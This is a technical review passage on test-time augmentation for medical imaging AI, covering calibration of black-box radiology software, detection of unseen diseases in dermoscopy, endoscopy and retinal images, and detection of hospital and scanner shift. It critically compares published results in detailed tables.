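Many hospitals buy radiology software as a black box that takes a scan and returns a probability, with no access to its embeddings, weights or training data. TTA is still possible because it needs only inputs and outputs. In September 2026, Le, Paschali and colleagues presented a library of augmentations for such software in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*. It alters three-dimensional CT scans by scaling, rotation, shearing, motion blur, noise or undersampling (imitating a scanner that takes fewer measurements). Each of the six types has low, medium and high severity levels, which makes 18 views per scan.

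A board-eligible radiologist, who has finished training but not yet passed the final certifying exam, reviewed all the severity levels for clinical plausibility. Medium undersampling, for example, approximates a 50% reduction in dose. Most studies are less careful, but a clinically plausible change can still alter the correct reading. A small clot could well be invisible on a real half-dose scan, and the software should then lower its predicted probability of a clot.

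Le and colleagues used the views to improve calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a program gives 100 patients an 80% probability of a clot and only 60 have one, the gap for that group is 0.20. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts scans into ten groups by predicted probability and averages these gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if disease is present and 0 if it is not. Lower values are better for both measures.

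To imitate commercial products, they trained a CT network for two tasks, detecting pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). They then treated it as a black box. All scans had 224 × 224 × 160 voxels, with 3,676 test scans for embolism and 4,354 for haemorrhage. They compared six ways of combining the original probability with those from the views:

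- Equal weighting takes a plain average.
- Max weighting takes the highest probability that each class reaches in any view.
- Greedy policy search (GPS) averages up to three predictions, chosen on labelled validation scans.
- V-ATTA learns one weight per augmentation type and blends the result with the original prediction, without ever changing the label.
- AugTTA, a method from Shanmugam and colleagues, learns a separate weight for every view.
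- DualTTA, the new method, combines separate weights with blending.

DualTTA computes

p̃ = (1 − ω) p₀ + ω p̂

where p₀ is the original prediction, p̂ is the weighted average of the views and ω sets how much the views count. If the blend would change the label, DualTTA reduces ω until it does not. It makes an exception if the top probability in p̂ exceeds the one in p₀ by more than 0.10. Since no probability can exceed 1, DualTTA can never overturn a label to which the software gave 90% or more, so it cannot correct the most confident mistakes.

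The table shows averages over three trained networks per task. Temperature scaling, dropout and averaging several networks were used as comparison methods, and none of them treats the software as a black box. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant chosen on labelled scans.

| Method | ECE, embolism | Brier, embolism | ECE, haemorrhage | Brier, haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
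| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.231 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Dropout | 0.240 | 0.231 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Average of three networks | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Equal weighting | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| Max weighting | 0.336 | 0.293 | 0.229 | 0.180 |
| GPS | 0.206 | 0.215 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| V-ATTA | 0.129 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| AugTTA | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.074 |

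DualTTA reduced the expected calibration error by 54% for embolism and 43% for haemorrhage. On haemorrhage, its lead over V-ATTA, temperature scaling and the average of three networks was much smaller than the variation between training runs. For embolism, using all the augmentation types and severities worked better than using any single type or severity, while for haemorrhage the choice made little difference.

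The embolism result is less impressive than it looks. About 24% of the patients had an embolism, so a program that gave everyone a probability of 24% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.18, roughly the same as DualTTA's. The underlying network was weak, with an AUROC of 0.651. A hospital could also use its labelled scans to fit a curve from the software's original probabilities to the observed frequency of disease, which needs no extra views or access to the network. The study did not include this method.

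Software can also be well calibrated on a hospital's usual patients and still give a confident diagnosis for a knee X-ray, so better calibration doesn't show that it can detect OOD images. The study didn't test OOD detection, and it averaged the views instead of scoring their disagreement. Averaging didn't help the software rank patients either, which is closer to what a detector has to do. The AUROC for embolism was 0.635 with AugTTA, slightly below the original, and for haemorrhage it stayed at about 0.94 to 0.96 with every method.

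### A valid view can still be unfamiliar

A radiologist can judge whether an altered scan is plausible, but not whether the network can handle it. The two can differ widely, as shown by *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, a single-author preprint from April 2026 that tested four models on 28 × 28 pixel images of colorectal tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. The augmented views combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur and changes in brightness and contrast. The table shows percentage accuracy for the original image alone and for the average of 50 views.

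| Model | Colorectal tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3 → 46.0 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 74.7 → 67.1 |
| Two-layer network | 50.4 → 49.9 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 79.5 → 70.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 73.2 | 94.5 → 79.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0 → 55.4 | 74.2 → 75.8 | 95.7 → 85.7 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, although three of the drops were smaller than one percentage point. The only gain was 1.6 points, for the ResNet-18 on skin lesions. The convolutional networks' losses were largest with a single view, at up to 43 points, and averaging 100 views recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Averaging should have recovered the rest if the views had only added noise, so the views had pushed the predictions consistently in the wrong direction.

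The preprint attributes this mainly to batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps their internal values in a steady range. During training, it takes each feature, subtracts its mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of these two numbers, and it uses the stored values after training:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose a feature responds to the sharp edges of cells, with a stored mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. An ordinary image gives a value of 12, which normalizes to +1. A blurred copy might give 4, which normalizes to −3, a value that later layers rarely received during training. The same happens to thousands of features at once, and the errors carry forward from layer to layer. The networks in this study were trained only on unaltered images, so their stored means and standard deviations did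 not account for blurred or rotated ones.

Batch normalisation is probably only part of the explanation. The logistic regression and the two-layer network don't use it, yet they lost eight to nine points on blood cells. Recomputing the stored numbers from the altered images helped the ResNet-18 on blood cells, where the drop with ten views shrank from 9.2 points to 1.3, but it made results worse on colorectal tissue. Image size also matters, because a 15-degree rotation changes a large share of the pixels in a 28 × 28 image. The drop may be much smaller for larger scans and for networks trained on altered images.

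An augmentation can itself push a familiar scan out of distribution. Flips and rotations do not change how a pathologist would read a patch of colorectal tissue, but a consistency check that used these augmentations would flag ordinary patches because the network could not classify the altered copies. Changing only brightness, contrast and blur did less harm than flips, rotations and crops. On blood cells, the ResNet-18 averaged 90.1% over 25 views with these milder changes, compared with 88.1% over geometric views.

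Keeping the alterations within the training range, as Bisbal and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem. But the network is then more likely to have learned to ignore the alteration on every image, familiar or not, so the developer still has to measure the effect.

### Pixel distance does not predict the effect

Kalita and Singh checked whether it works to choose augmentations that change the pixels by equal amounts. For each of their six augmentations, they enlarged the original and altered images to 224 × 224 pixels and measured the distance between them, defined as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. They also recorded how often the label changed in four frozen convolutional networks. Each cell gives the distance, then the share of labels that changed.

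| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 photographs, 32 × 32 | Intel-Scene photographs, 150 × 150 | OCTMNIST retinal scans, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 15.2, 9.8% | 50.9, 5.2% | 0.0, 0.0% |
| Brightness raised by 10% | 19.1, 2.8% | 18.1, 1.2% | 8.3, 3.7% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.6, 6.1% | 2.6, 2.0% | 2.6, 21.9% |
| Contrast raised by 10% | 7.6, 2.5% | 8.0, 1.1% | 5.4, 3.6% |
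| Slight blur | 5.5, 9.1% | 7.6, 2.5% | 6.1, 14.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.3, 21.7% | 7.5, 3.2% | 0.6, 2.3% |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range changed 21.9% of the labels on the retinal scans but only 2.0% on the Intel-Scene photographs, although it moved both sets of images the same distance. Raising the brightness of the retinal scans moved them three times as far as the noise did but changed only 3.7% of their labels.

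The two-degree rotation had no effect on the retinal scans because they were only 28 pixels wide. The outermost pixels of an image that size are 13.5 pixels from its centre lines, and a two-degree turn moves them by less than half a pixel horizontally or vertically. The software filled each position from the nearest original pixel, which was always the one already there. At 32 pixels, the corners move by slightly more than half a pixel, so some values change. An augmentation that works on full-size scans can therefore do nothing on small copies, and a developer who only reads the settings will not notice.

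The audit measures the augmentations' effect but not their validity. To check validity, Kalita and Singh showed a vision-language model 360 altered photographs and 60 originals, and the model assigned every image to its original class. No person reviewed the images and none was a retinal scan, so it is unclear whether the noise left every diagnosis recognisable.

### How strong is tolerable?

Kalita and Singh also applied their augmentations at five strengths to CIFAR-10, using the fourteen networks trained fully on it. The consistency score's AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.903 at the mildest strength to 0.755 at the strongest. When they chose the strength using separate images, they picked the mildest in 40 of 42 runs. They tested nothing weaker, so the best strength may be lower still. These results are for detecting wrong predictions, and the best strength for OOD detection might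 be different.

Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, found trouble at both ends. They used consistency to rank segmentation models on new data, rather than to flag single scans. They argue that alterations must be "tolerable", because with very weak ones all models stay stable and with very strong ones even good models become inconsistent. The correlation between consistency and accuracy, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, showed this in several tests:

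- On one set of cell nuclei, noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.05 was too weak, and the correlation was only 0.18. On three other sets, the same noise gave 0.64 to 0.86.
- On electron microscope images of rat brain, the correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 as the noise rose from about 0.01 to 0.2.
- With dropout instead of noise, the correlation on the rat images fell from 0.84 to 0.65 as the dropout rate rose from 5% to 10%.

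The usable range of augmentation strengths can be wide, but it depends on the images and the network. Noise of up to 0.05 was too weak for one set of nuclei images, while noise of 0.01 changed a fifth of the labels on small retinal scans.

Talks and colleagues also argue that an alteration need not look realistic, because its purpose is to test how close the predictions are to a decision boundary. That is reasonable for ranking models, which all receive the same altered images. It is riskier for flagging a single patient's scan, because an alteration that hides the lesion should change the prediction, and the check would then flag the scan even though the model responded correctly.

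### Choosing a set

These results suggest a procedure that a hospital or developer could follow before using a consistency check:

1. **Clinical review.** List the variations that the hospital's own scanners, staff and laboratories produce. Ask a radiologist or pathologist to read altered scans at each strength without seeing the originals, and discard any setting that changes the reading.
2. **Flip rates on familiar scans.** Run each remaining augmentation separately on held-out ID scans, at the size that the network will receive in use. Record how often the label changes, how far the probabilities move and whether accuracy falls. With 1,000 scans, a measured flip rate of 3% is accurate to within about one percentage point.
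3. **Removal of null and destructive augmentations.** Drop any that leaves the pixels or the outputs unchanged, as the two-degree rotation did. Weaken or drop any that changes many correct predictions. No study has established a general cut-off, so the limit depends on how many false alarms the hospital can handle.
4. **A check on held-out shifts.** Choose the final set using one kind of unfamiliar scan, such as films from another scanner, and test it on a different kind, such as an unseen disease. Compare it with MSP and the logit margin on the same scans. A gain on one shift may not carry over to another, as Kalita and Singh found with noisy photographs.

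The set of augmentations should then stay fixed, because scores from different sets are not comparable. Kalita and Singh ranked their models by average consistency under six augmentations. Rankings based on only one of the six had an average correlation of 0.44 with the full ranking, and those based on five averaged 0.88. Changing even one augmentation therefore means measuring the ID scans again and setting a new threshold.

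## Does it recognise diseases and images the model was never taught?

A 2020 study of skin lesions and a 2024 study of endoscopy most directly test whether altering images helps detect diseases the model has never seen. A 2023 study of retinal photographs also used test-time augmentation, but only as a comparison method. Together, the three studies only weakly support treating disagreement between a model's outputs on altered copies of an image as a sign of a new disease.

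### Skin lesions

Combalia, Hueto and colleagues explored the idea in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2020), using magnified skin photographs from two International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) competitions. The 2018 collection has 10,015 training images in seven diagnostic classes, and the 2019 collection has 25,331 in eight. They trained an EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, and ran it 100 times on each test image with TTA, with dropout or with both. For TTA, they randomly rotated and shifted the image and changed its colours. They then computed the entropy, variance and Bhattacharyya coefficient from the 100 outputs. Entropy can be high even when the outputs agree, as with scan C.

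Combalia and colleagues created unseen classes in the 2018 data by moving some diagnoses from the training set to the test set, then retrained the network. For the 2019 data, they used the competition's test set of 8,238 images, which includes an "unknown" category absent from the training labels. They concluded that the uncertainty measures could detect OOD images, but that choosing a threshold is hard without examples of such images.

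Torop, Ghimire and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection*, quote an AUROC of 0.80 for this work. The unseen classes were dermatofibroma (a harmless fibrous lump) and vascular lesions, two of the rarest diagnoses. But Torop and colleagues attribute the figure to the dropout-based method, so it is not evidence for TTA alone. Kurz and colleagues' review found that combining TTA with dropout did best, so TTA probably added something. It is unclear how much, or whether the combination was better than MSP.

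The training may have limited what TTA could add. Combalia and colleagues trained their network on photographs of lesions that they rotated by up to 180 degrees, mirrored, cropped and slightly recoloured. Its output may therefore also have stayed consistent under the same changes to photographs of the unseen diagnoses, which are the same kind of image.

Torop and colleagues held back the same two diagnoses but used a contrastive network, with augmentation only in training. They scored each image by its distance from familiar embeddings. The best AUROCs of their two scoring methods were 0.78 and 0.79 on images from Vienna, but only 0.64 and 0.56 on images from Barcelona, where hair or black borders often obscure the lesion. The same embeddings separated Vienna images from Barcelona images with an AUROC of about 0.95, even when all the images showed ordinary moles. The embeddings evidently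 reflected where an image came from more than whether its diagnosis was new. A detector can therefore score well without recognising unseen diseases if the test takes its images of them from a different hospital.

### Why a new disease can look familiar

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) left actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, out of the training data. They trained on 26,400 images of seven other diagnoses, including squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer that can develop from actinic keratosis. They did not evaluate test-time augmentation (TTA), but they found that existing detectors were good at detecting images from another domain and poor at detecting new diseases that shared many features with the familiar ones.

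Skin diseases often resemble one another. Seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, can look like a mole, a melanoma or either of two other common skin cancers. A network that has never seen actinic keratosis will probably label it as the known disease it most resembles. If the resemblance is strong, the logit margin will be large and the wrong label will probably stay the same under augmentation.

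The label is more likely to change under augmentation if the new disease resembles two known ones about equally. But the margin between their scores is then small, so MSP would probably flag the image after a single pass. Nobody seems to have measured how often the model gives an image of a new disease a large margin, yet its output changes a lot when the image is altered.

A model's answer can also be unstable for diseases it was taught. Even trained doctors find it hard to tell some moles from melanomas, and a network trained on both may switch between the two diagnoses when such an image is augmented. A disagreement score would then rank the ambiguous mole as more likely to be out-of-distribution than the actinic keratosis.

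Rare diagnoses also cause false alarms. Mohseni and colleagues found that a single confidence threshold mostly rejected images from the less common classes, because the network gave those classes lower probabilities. A disagreement score may well do the same. Their test set had 1,892 images of known diagnoses, including 24 of dermatofibroma and 29 of vascular lesions. A detector could flag all 53 and still have a false-alarm rate of only 2.8%, well within the usual 5% limit. Developers should therefore check the rate for each diagnosis separately.

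As a remedy, Mohseni and colleagues gave each diagnosis its own yes-or-no output and its own threshold. If no output passes its threshold, the network labels the image as an unseen disease. Its balanced accuracy, which is the share of images labelled correctly in each class, averaged over the classes, was 58% for the seven known diagnoses and the unseen one. Because clinics differ in how many new diseases they see, they varied the number of unseen images in the test set. The separate thresholds improved overall accuracy when there were many unseen images and reduced it when there were few.

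### Endoscopy: scoring an altered image

*TTA-OOD* (Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) alters the image, runs the model on the altered version and applies an existing OOD score to the result. It replaces the score s(x) with s(T(x)), where x is the image and T is the alteration. T can combine several changes, but the method makes only one altered image and never compares it with the original.

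The method relies on the alteration pushing unfamiliar images further from the training data than familiar ones. Suppose a healthy image has a suspicion score of 2 and an image of a polyp has a score of 3. If flipping both images raises the scores to 2.2 and 5, the polyp becomes easier to detect. But if flipping makes the polyp look more like healthy tissue and lowers its score to 1, TTA-OOD will miss it. A disagreement score would flag that change, because it measures how far the output moved regardless of direction.

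Pokhrel and colleagues tested this on Kvasir v2, a public collection of 8,000 endoscopy images in eight classes. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on 2,400 images, each 224 × 224 pixels, from three classes of healthy landmarks: the Z-line (where the oesophagus meets the stomach), the pylorus (the stomach's exit) and the caecum (the start of the large bowel). They then tested both models on 600 healthy images and 5,000 abnormal images from the five classes left out of training: oesophagitis, polyps, ulcerative colitis, polyps that a doctor had lifted and dyed for removal, and the dyed edges left after removal.

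The table compares the original images with images flipped both horizontally and vertically (a 180° rotation). Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR95, which here is the share of abnormal images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of healthy ones. ODIN is a version of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly adjusts the image. ViM combines the embedding with the logits.

| Score | ResNet-18, original | ResNet-18, flipped | Transformer, original | Transformer, flipped |
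|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.876, 33.1% | 0.880, 34.9% | 0.859, 39.7% | 0.864, 36.6% |
| ODIN | 0.870, 40.5% | 0.871, 41.1% | 0.838, 42.1% | 0.842, 41.3% |
| Energy | 0.860, 43.3% | 0.864, 42.0% | 0.835, 43.1% | 0.834, 43.8% |
| Largest logit | 0.860, 43.0% | 0.865, 41.8% | 0.835, 43.1% | 0.834, 43.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.886, 33.1% | 0.896, 31.3% | 0.931, 25.7% | 0.914, 23.5% |
| ViM | 0.897, 29.9% | 0.904, 26.7% | 0.937, 26.3% | 0.928, 20.9% |

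Pokhrel and colleagues' tables do not support their claim that the improvement was consistent across all the scores. The team tried seven combinations of flips and colour changes with six scores on two networks, which makes 84 comparisons with the original images. The AUROC rose in 44, fell in 39 and stayed the same in one. On the transformer, all seven combinations lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance.

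The FPR95 results are better, with improvements in 54 of 84 comparisons. The largest improvements were for ViM on the transformer, where adding a colour change to the two flips reduced FPR95 from 26.3% to 20.3%. That reduction could matter in a clinic, but the threshold depends on the roughly 30 most suspicious of 600 healthy images. The study also does not report how much FPR95 varies between training runs.

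Choosing the best alteration after seeing the test results also makes the method look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured a similar effect on natural images. Lee and Kang tuned a single constant in a distance-based detector, either on part of the OOD dataset used for testing or on other OOD datasets. Tuning on images from the test dataset raised the AUROC by 0.005 with ImageNet networks and by 0.015 with CIFAR-100 networks. This advantage disappeared when they set aside a separate OOD dataset for tuning. In the endoscopy study, the best alteration for each score raised the AUROC by at most 0.014, and usually by less than 0.01, so selection alone could account for gains of that size.

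### Did the unfamiliar images drift further?

Pokhrel and colleagues measured drift as the change in the mean score of the abnormal images. With both flips, the mean ViM score rose from 6.70 to 9.41, while the mean score based on the largest logit barely changed, from 5.98 to 6.03. They did not report the change for healthy images. If their scores rose by the same amount, the flips would not make the two groups any easier to separate. ViM's AUROC changed by less than 0.01 on either network under the same flips, so the healthy images may have drifted nearly as far.

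They also tested two stronger alterations on the ResNet-18. "Equalise" spreads the brightness values more evenly, and "invert" turns the image into a negative.

| Alteration | Largest logit | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.860, 43.0% | 0.897, 29.9% |
| Horizontal flip | 0.864, 39.9% | 0.898, 27.7% |
| Vertical flip | 0.862, 41.2% | 0.895, 26.4% |
| Colour jitter | 0.859, 41.2% | 0.898, 28.5% |
| Equalise | 0.864, 46.9% | 0.904, 30.0% |
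| Invert | 0.823, 58.9% | 0.892, 33.9% |

Inverting the image made both scores worse, probably because a negative is unfamiliar to the network whatever the image shows. Equalising raised both AUROCs but also increased the share of abnormal images accepted.

The network and its training seem to matter far more than any of these alterations. In Chhetri and colleagues' endoscopy test, which also held out everything except three healthy landmarks, MSP scored 0.51, compared with 0.876 on Pokhrel and colleagues' ResNet-18.

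### Why separating healthy from abnormal may be too easy

Two of the five unseen classes contain dye, which a doctor applied after finding the polyp. The dye is conspicuous, and by then the doctor doesn't need software to find the polyp. The five classes have 1,000 images each, so the overall AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs. If ViM separated the dyed images perfectly, its overall AUROC of 0.897 on the ResNet-18 would mean an average of only 0.83 on the three disease classes.

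The healthy images come from only three places in the digestive tract, while polyps and ulcerative colitis can occur anywhere in the large bowel. The detector may therefore be flagging an unfamiliar location instead of a disease. Most of an endoscopy shows tissue between those three places, and the network would not have been trained on even healthy images of it. The test included no healthy images of this tissue, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms they would cause.

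Disease was also present in 89% of the test images, a far higher share than in practice. If a detector flagged 5% of healthy images and 70% of abnormal ones, 99% of its alarms would be correct in this test set, but only 12% would be correct if 10 of every 1,000 images were abnormal.

A hospital would also normally train its classifier on both healthy tissue and common diseases. The method must then distinguish an unseen disease from the diseases in the training data, as it had to with actinic keratosis in the skin study. This is harder than detecting an unseen disease with a classifier trained only on healthy landmarks.

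### Retinal photographs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, ran a test closer to that situation. They trained a ResNet-50 on 6,016 retinal photographs, resized to 256 × 256 pixels, in nine categories that included normal eyes, glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. They compared their method, UIOS, with TTA, dropout, an ensemble of networks and the entropy of a single prediction.

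UIOS makes the network report an amount of evidence for each category, eₖ, which cannot be negative. Its uncertainty score is

u = K / Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

where K is the number of categories. With nine categories and no evidence for any of them, u is 9/9, or 1. With total evidence of 81, it is 9/90, or 0.1. The score therefore keeps the overall amount of evidence, which softmax discards.

At its chosen threshold of 0.116, UIOS flagged about 10% of ordinary test images, 87% of 1,380 photographs of unseen diseases from the same clinics, and 82% of 502 from a public collection. UIOS had the highest detection rate on the first set of unseen diseases, and the entropy of a single prediction did slightly better than UIOS on the second, so TTA was not the best method on either. This is evidence against relying on TTA to detect new retinal diseases, although a fair ranking would require all the methods to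 have the same false-alarm rate.

In the public collection, UIOS flagged 23% of the photographs of trained conditions and 82% of the photographs of unseen diseases, so the change of source explains only part of the result. It flagged 48% of early or ambiguous cases of the trained conditions, which were harder. An ophthalmologist would therefore receive many flagged images of diseases the network had been taught.

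### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent medical work on unseen classes has mostly used methods that do not measure disagreement between augmented views. For example, *MaRS* (2026) tested on the 2018 skin images, with moles and melanomas as the unseen classes and all other lesions as the familiar ones. Its score measures the part of an embedding that a simple model of the training data cannot reconstruct. *DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) scored endoscopy images by combining image features with a comparison between images and text.

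Nobody appears to have published a test in these years of whether a disagreement score can detect an unseen disease on chest X-rays. The closest recent evidence is from Kalita and Singh's tests on natural images, where the consistency score was slightly worse than MSP at detecting new kinds of object.

MSP is a weak baseline for unseen diseases. In 2025, Gutbrod and colleagues tested it on a classifier of cell images from one tumour type. Its AUROC averaged 0.56 on other tumour types and 0.81 on cell images from unrelated medical applications. The best detector, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, averaged 0.92 on the other tumour types. But it also distinguished ordinary images of the original tumour type from images of the same type acquired under different conditions, with an AUROC of 0.99. Some of its success on new tumours may therefore come from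 differences in how laboratories prepared or scanned the tissue.

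## Does it detect real changes of hospital, scanner and patients?

When a hospital installs a classifier trained elsewhere, the detector should pick up the differences between laboratories that were a nuisance in the test. There is very little direct evidence on whether augmentation-based scores detect these differences.

*Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) and *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) measured such scores on lymph node slides from hospitals that had supplied no training data, but tested only whether the scores detect wrong predictions. In radiology, Chapagai and colleagues' comparison of mirrored chest films also measured errors. Gonzalez and Mukhopadhyay tested the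 detection of new scanners on cardiac MRI, but their contrastive loss, used alone, accepted at least 60% of the scans from other manufacturers. No published study seems to have measured how well disagreement between views detects both a new hospital and the model's mistakes there.

### Why artificial blur is a poor substitute

Researchers often imitate a new hospital by adding blur, noise or a colour change to their own test images. This requires no new labelling, because every altered image keeps its label. But it changes only one property of the image, whereas a real move to another hospital can also change the patients, their diseases and the people who label the images, all at once.

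Mehrtens and colleagues found that a network can lose much of its accuracy at new clinics even when their make of scanner is familiar. They used 50 slides from five Dutch clinics, training on three clinics at a time and testing on the other two. When the new clinics used a make of scanner that was already in the training data, balanced accuracy on the median slide fell from 85.5% to 69.6%. In a second experiment, the new clinics used makes that were not in the training data, and balanced accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 74.0%. The two experiments had different training clinics and test slides, so they don't prove that a new scanner is harmless. But something other than the make of scanner evidently reduced accuracy a lot, and a simulated scanner change would not have reproduced that effect.

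Artificial damage can also make a consistency check look better than it is if one of the check's augmentations counteracts the damage, as blur did on Kalita and Singh's noisy photographs. A developer who tested only on noisy copies could easily overestimate how well the method would work at another hospital.

### What a sound test needs

The test scans should come from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training, the choice of augmentations or the threshold. One new hospital is not enough, since a method may do well at one and badly at the next. The new scans also need correct diagnoses, and the study should report two separate figures:

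- Shift detection is the AUROC for telling scans from the new hospital apart from held-out scans from the old one.
- Error detection is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions apart from correct ones, among the new hospital's scans alone.

Pooling the scans from both hospitals can make a useless error detector look informative. Suppose a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 scans at the old hospital and 200 of 1,000 at the new one, and a detector flags every scan from the new hospital and none from the old. It flags 80% of the errors (200 of 250) but only 46% of the correct predictions (800 of 1,750), so its pooled AUROC for error detection is 0.67. Within either hospital the AUROC is 0.5, because the detector gives every scan there the same score. Bernhardt et al. likewise found that methods with better OOD detection were not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar medical images.

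Getting reliable labels takes the most work. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an external test set of six rare findings, built from the NIH collection for a chest X-ray competition. Two radiologists each read 159 candidate films. They agreed that 30 showed at least one of the findings and disagreed about another 53. A third radiologist confirmed 49 of the disputed films, which left a test set of 79. A percentage measured on 79 films can be off by about 11 points in either direction. Because every film shows at least one of the rare findings, the set can't be used to measure how many false alarms a detector would raise on films without any of them.

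Without labels, a hospital can miss a serious failure. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* tested a classifier on an external set of 3,907 images, averaging its predictions over six views. Accuracy was 87.4%, but the classifier recognised only 39.6% of the cases of diabetic retinopathy. The AUROC was at least 0.966 for every class, so the classifier still generally ranked eyes with retinopathy above the others, but it usually gave another diagnosis the highest probability. A disagreement score may also miss such errors if they stay the same under augmentation.

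### From the Netherlands to Sweden

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues trained and validated ResNet-18 networks to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 270 slides from two Dutch hospitals. They tested the networks on 40,940 small patches from 129 other Dutch slides and 39,354 patches from 114 Swedish slides, with equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches in each set. The Swedish hospital had scanned some of its slides with a make of scanner not used for the Dutch slides.

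For TTA, they made 50 views of each patch with the same alterations they had used in training: flips, quarter turns, zooms of 80% to 120%, brightness changes of up to 35%, contrast changes of up to 50%, noise, blur, and small shifts in hue and saturation. They compared TTA with an ensemble of five separately trained networks, with 50 dropout passes, and with the softmax output of one network.

The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones, where the network labels a patch as tumour if the tumour probability is above 0.5. "Mean near 0.5" is the paper's own score, which is highest when the average tumour probability is close to 0.5.

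| Score | Dutch slides | Swedish slides |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one network | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| TTA, variance | 0.812 | 0.764 |
| TTA, mutual information | 0.816 | 0.768 |
| TTA, entropy of the mean | 0.807 | 0.761 |
| TTA, mean near 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.788 |
| Ensemble, variance | 0.824 | 0.768 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.828 | 0.769 |
| Ensemble, mean near 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Dropout, variance | 0.627 | 0.590 |

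On the Dutch slides, every TTA score did slightly better than softmax. On the Swedish slides, the two scores that measure disagreement, variance and mutual information, did slightly worse. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also tried labelling patches as tumour at thresholds of 10% and 90%. Variance scored 0.002 below softmax at 10% and 0.024 below it at 90%, while mutual information scored 0.007 above it at 10% and 0.027 below it at 90%. Disagreement between the five networks also lost its advantage, so the problem isn't specific to TTA. The score that averages the views and measures how close the mean is to one half stayed slightly ahead of softmax in both countries.

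The Swedish figures are inconsistent, however. With two classes, the entropy of the mean and the "mean near 0.5" score both depend only on how far the mean probability is from 0.5, so they must rank the patches in the same order and have the same AUROC. On the Dutch slides, both have an AUROC of 0.807, but on the Swedish slides the paper gives 0.761 for one and 0.788 for the other. At least one of these numbers is wrong or comes from different predictions. If the variance and mutual information figures have the same problem, some of their drop below softmax may be an artefact.

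Pocevičiūtė and colleagues thought that the network's outputs seemed to vary about as much on familiar slides as on unfamiliar ones. If so, disagreement would also be poor at detecting the move to Sweden, although they did not test this. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned during training to ignore these alterations on Dutch tissue, which looks much like Swedish tissue.

### Five clinics and three makes of scanner

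Mehrtens and colleagues had a similar task, but they divided the slides into larger tiles of 256 × 256 pixels and used a ResNet-34. Their ten TTA views combined random crops, quarter turns and changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation.

They measured error detection with an accuracy-reject curve. They discarded the most uncertain tiles, computed the balanced accuracy on the rest, and repeated this at increasing rejection rates. A larger area under the curve is better. The area depends both on the classifier's accuracy before any tiles are discarded and on how well the score ranks its errors, so a method can increase the area just by improving the predictions.

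These are the areas for a network trained on clinics with one make of scanner, where the two new clinics used other makes. "Confidence" is the top probability, taken after averaging the predictions if there are several.

| Score | Familiar clinics | New clinic 2 | New clinic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence | 0.906 | 0.893 | 0.954 |
| TTA, confidence | 0.932 | 0.897 | 0.970 |
| TTA, variance | 0.926 | 0.877 | 0.965 |
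| Ensemble of five, confidence | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.972 |
| Ensemble of five, variance | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The variance across views was again slightly worse than the confidence of the averaged prediction in all three columns. It was better than the confidence of a single network at clinic 4 and worse at clinic 2, but the clinic 2 difference of only 0.016 could easily be chance, since both figures had a standard deviation of 0.031 over five training runs. The ensemble did clearly better at clinic 2.

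Every method did better at clinic 4 than at the familiar clinics. Mehrtens and colleagues traced this to unusually large tumours in clinic 4's slides. The tumours filled whole tiles, and networks classify such tiles most confidently. The familiar clinics also contributed only two test slides each. A comparison between hospitals can therefore reflect which patients happened to be in the sample more than it reflects the scanner or the score.

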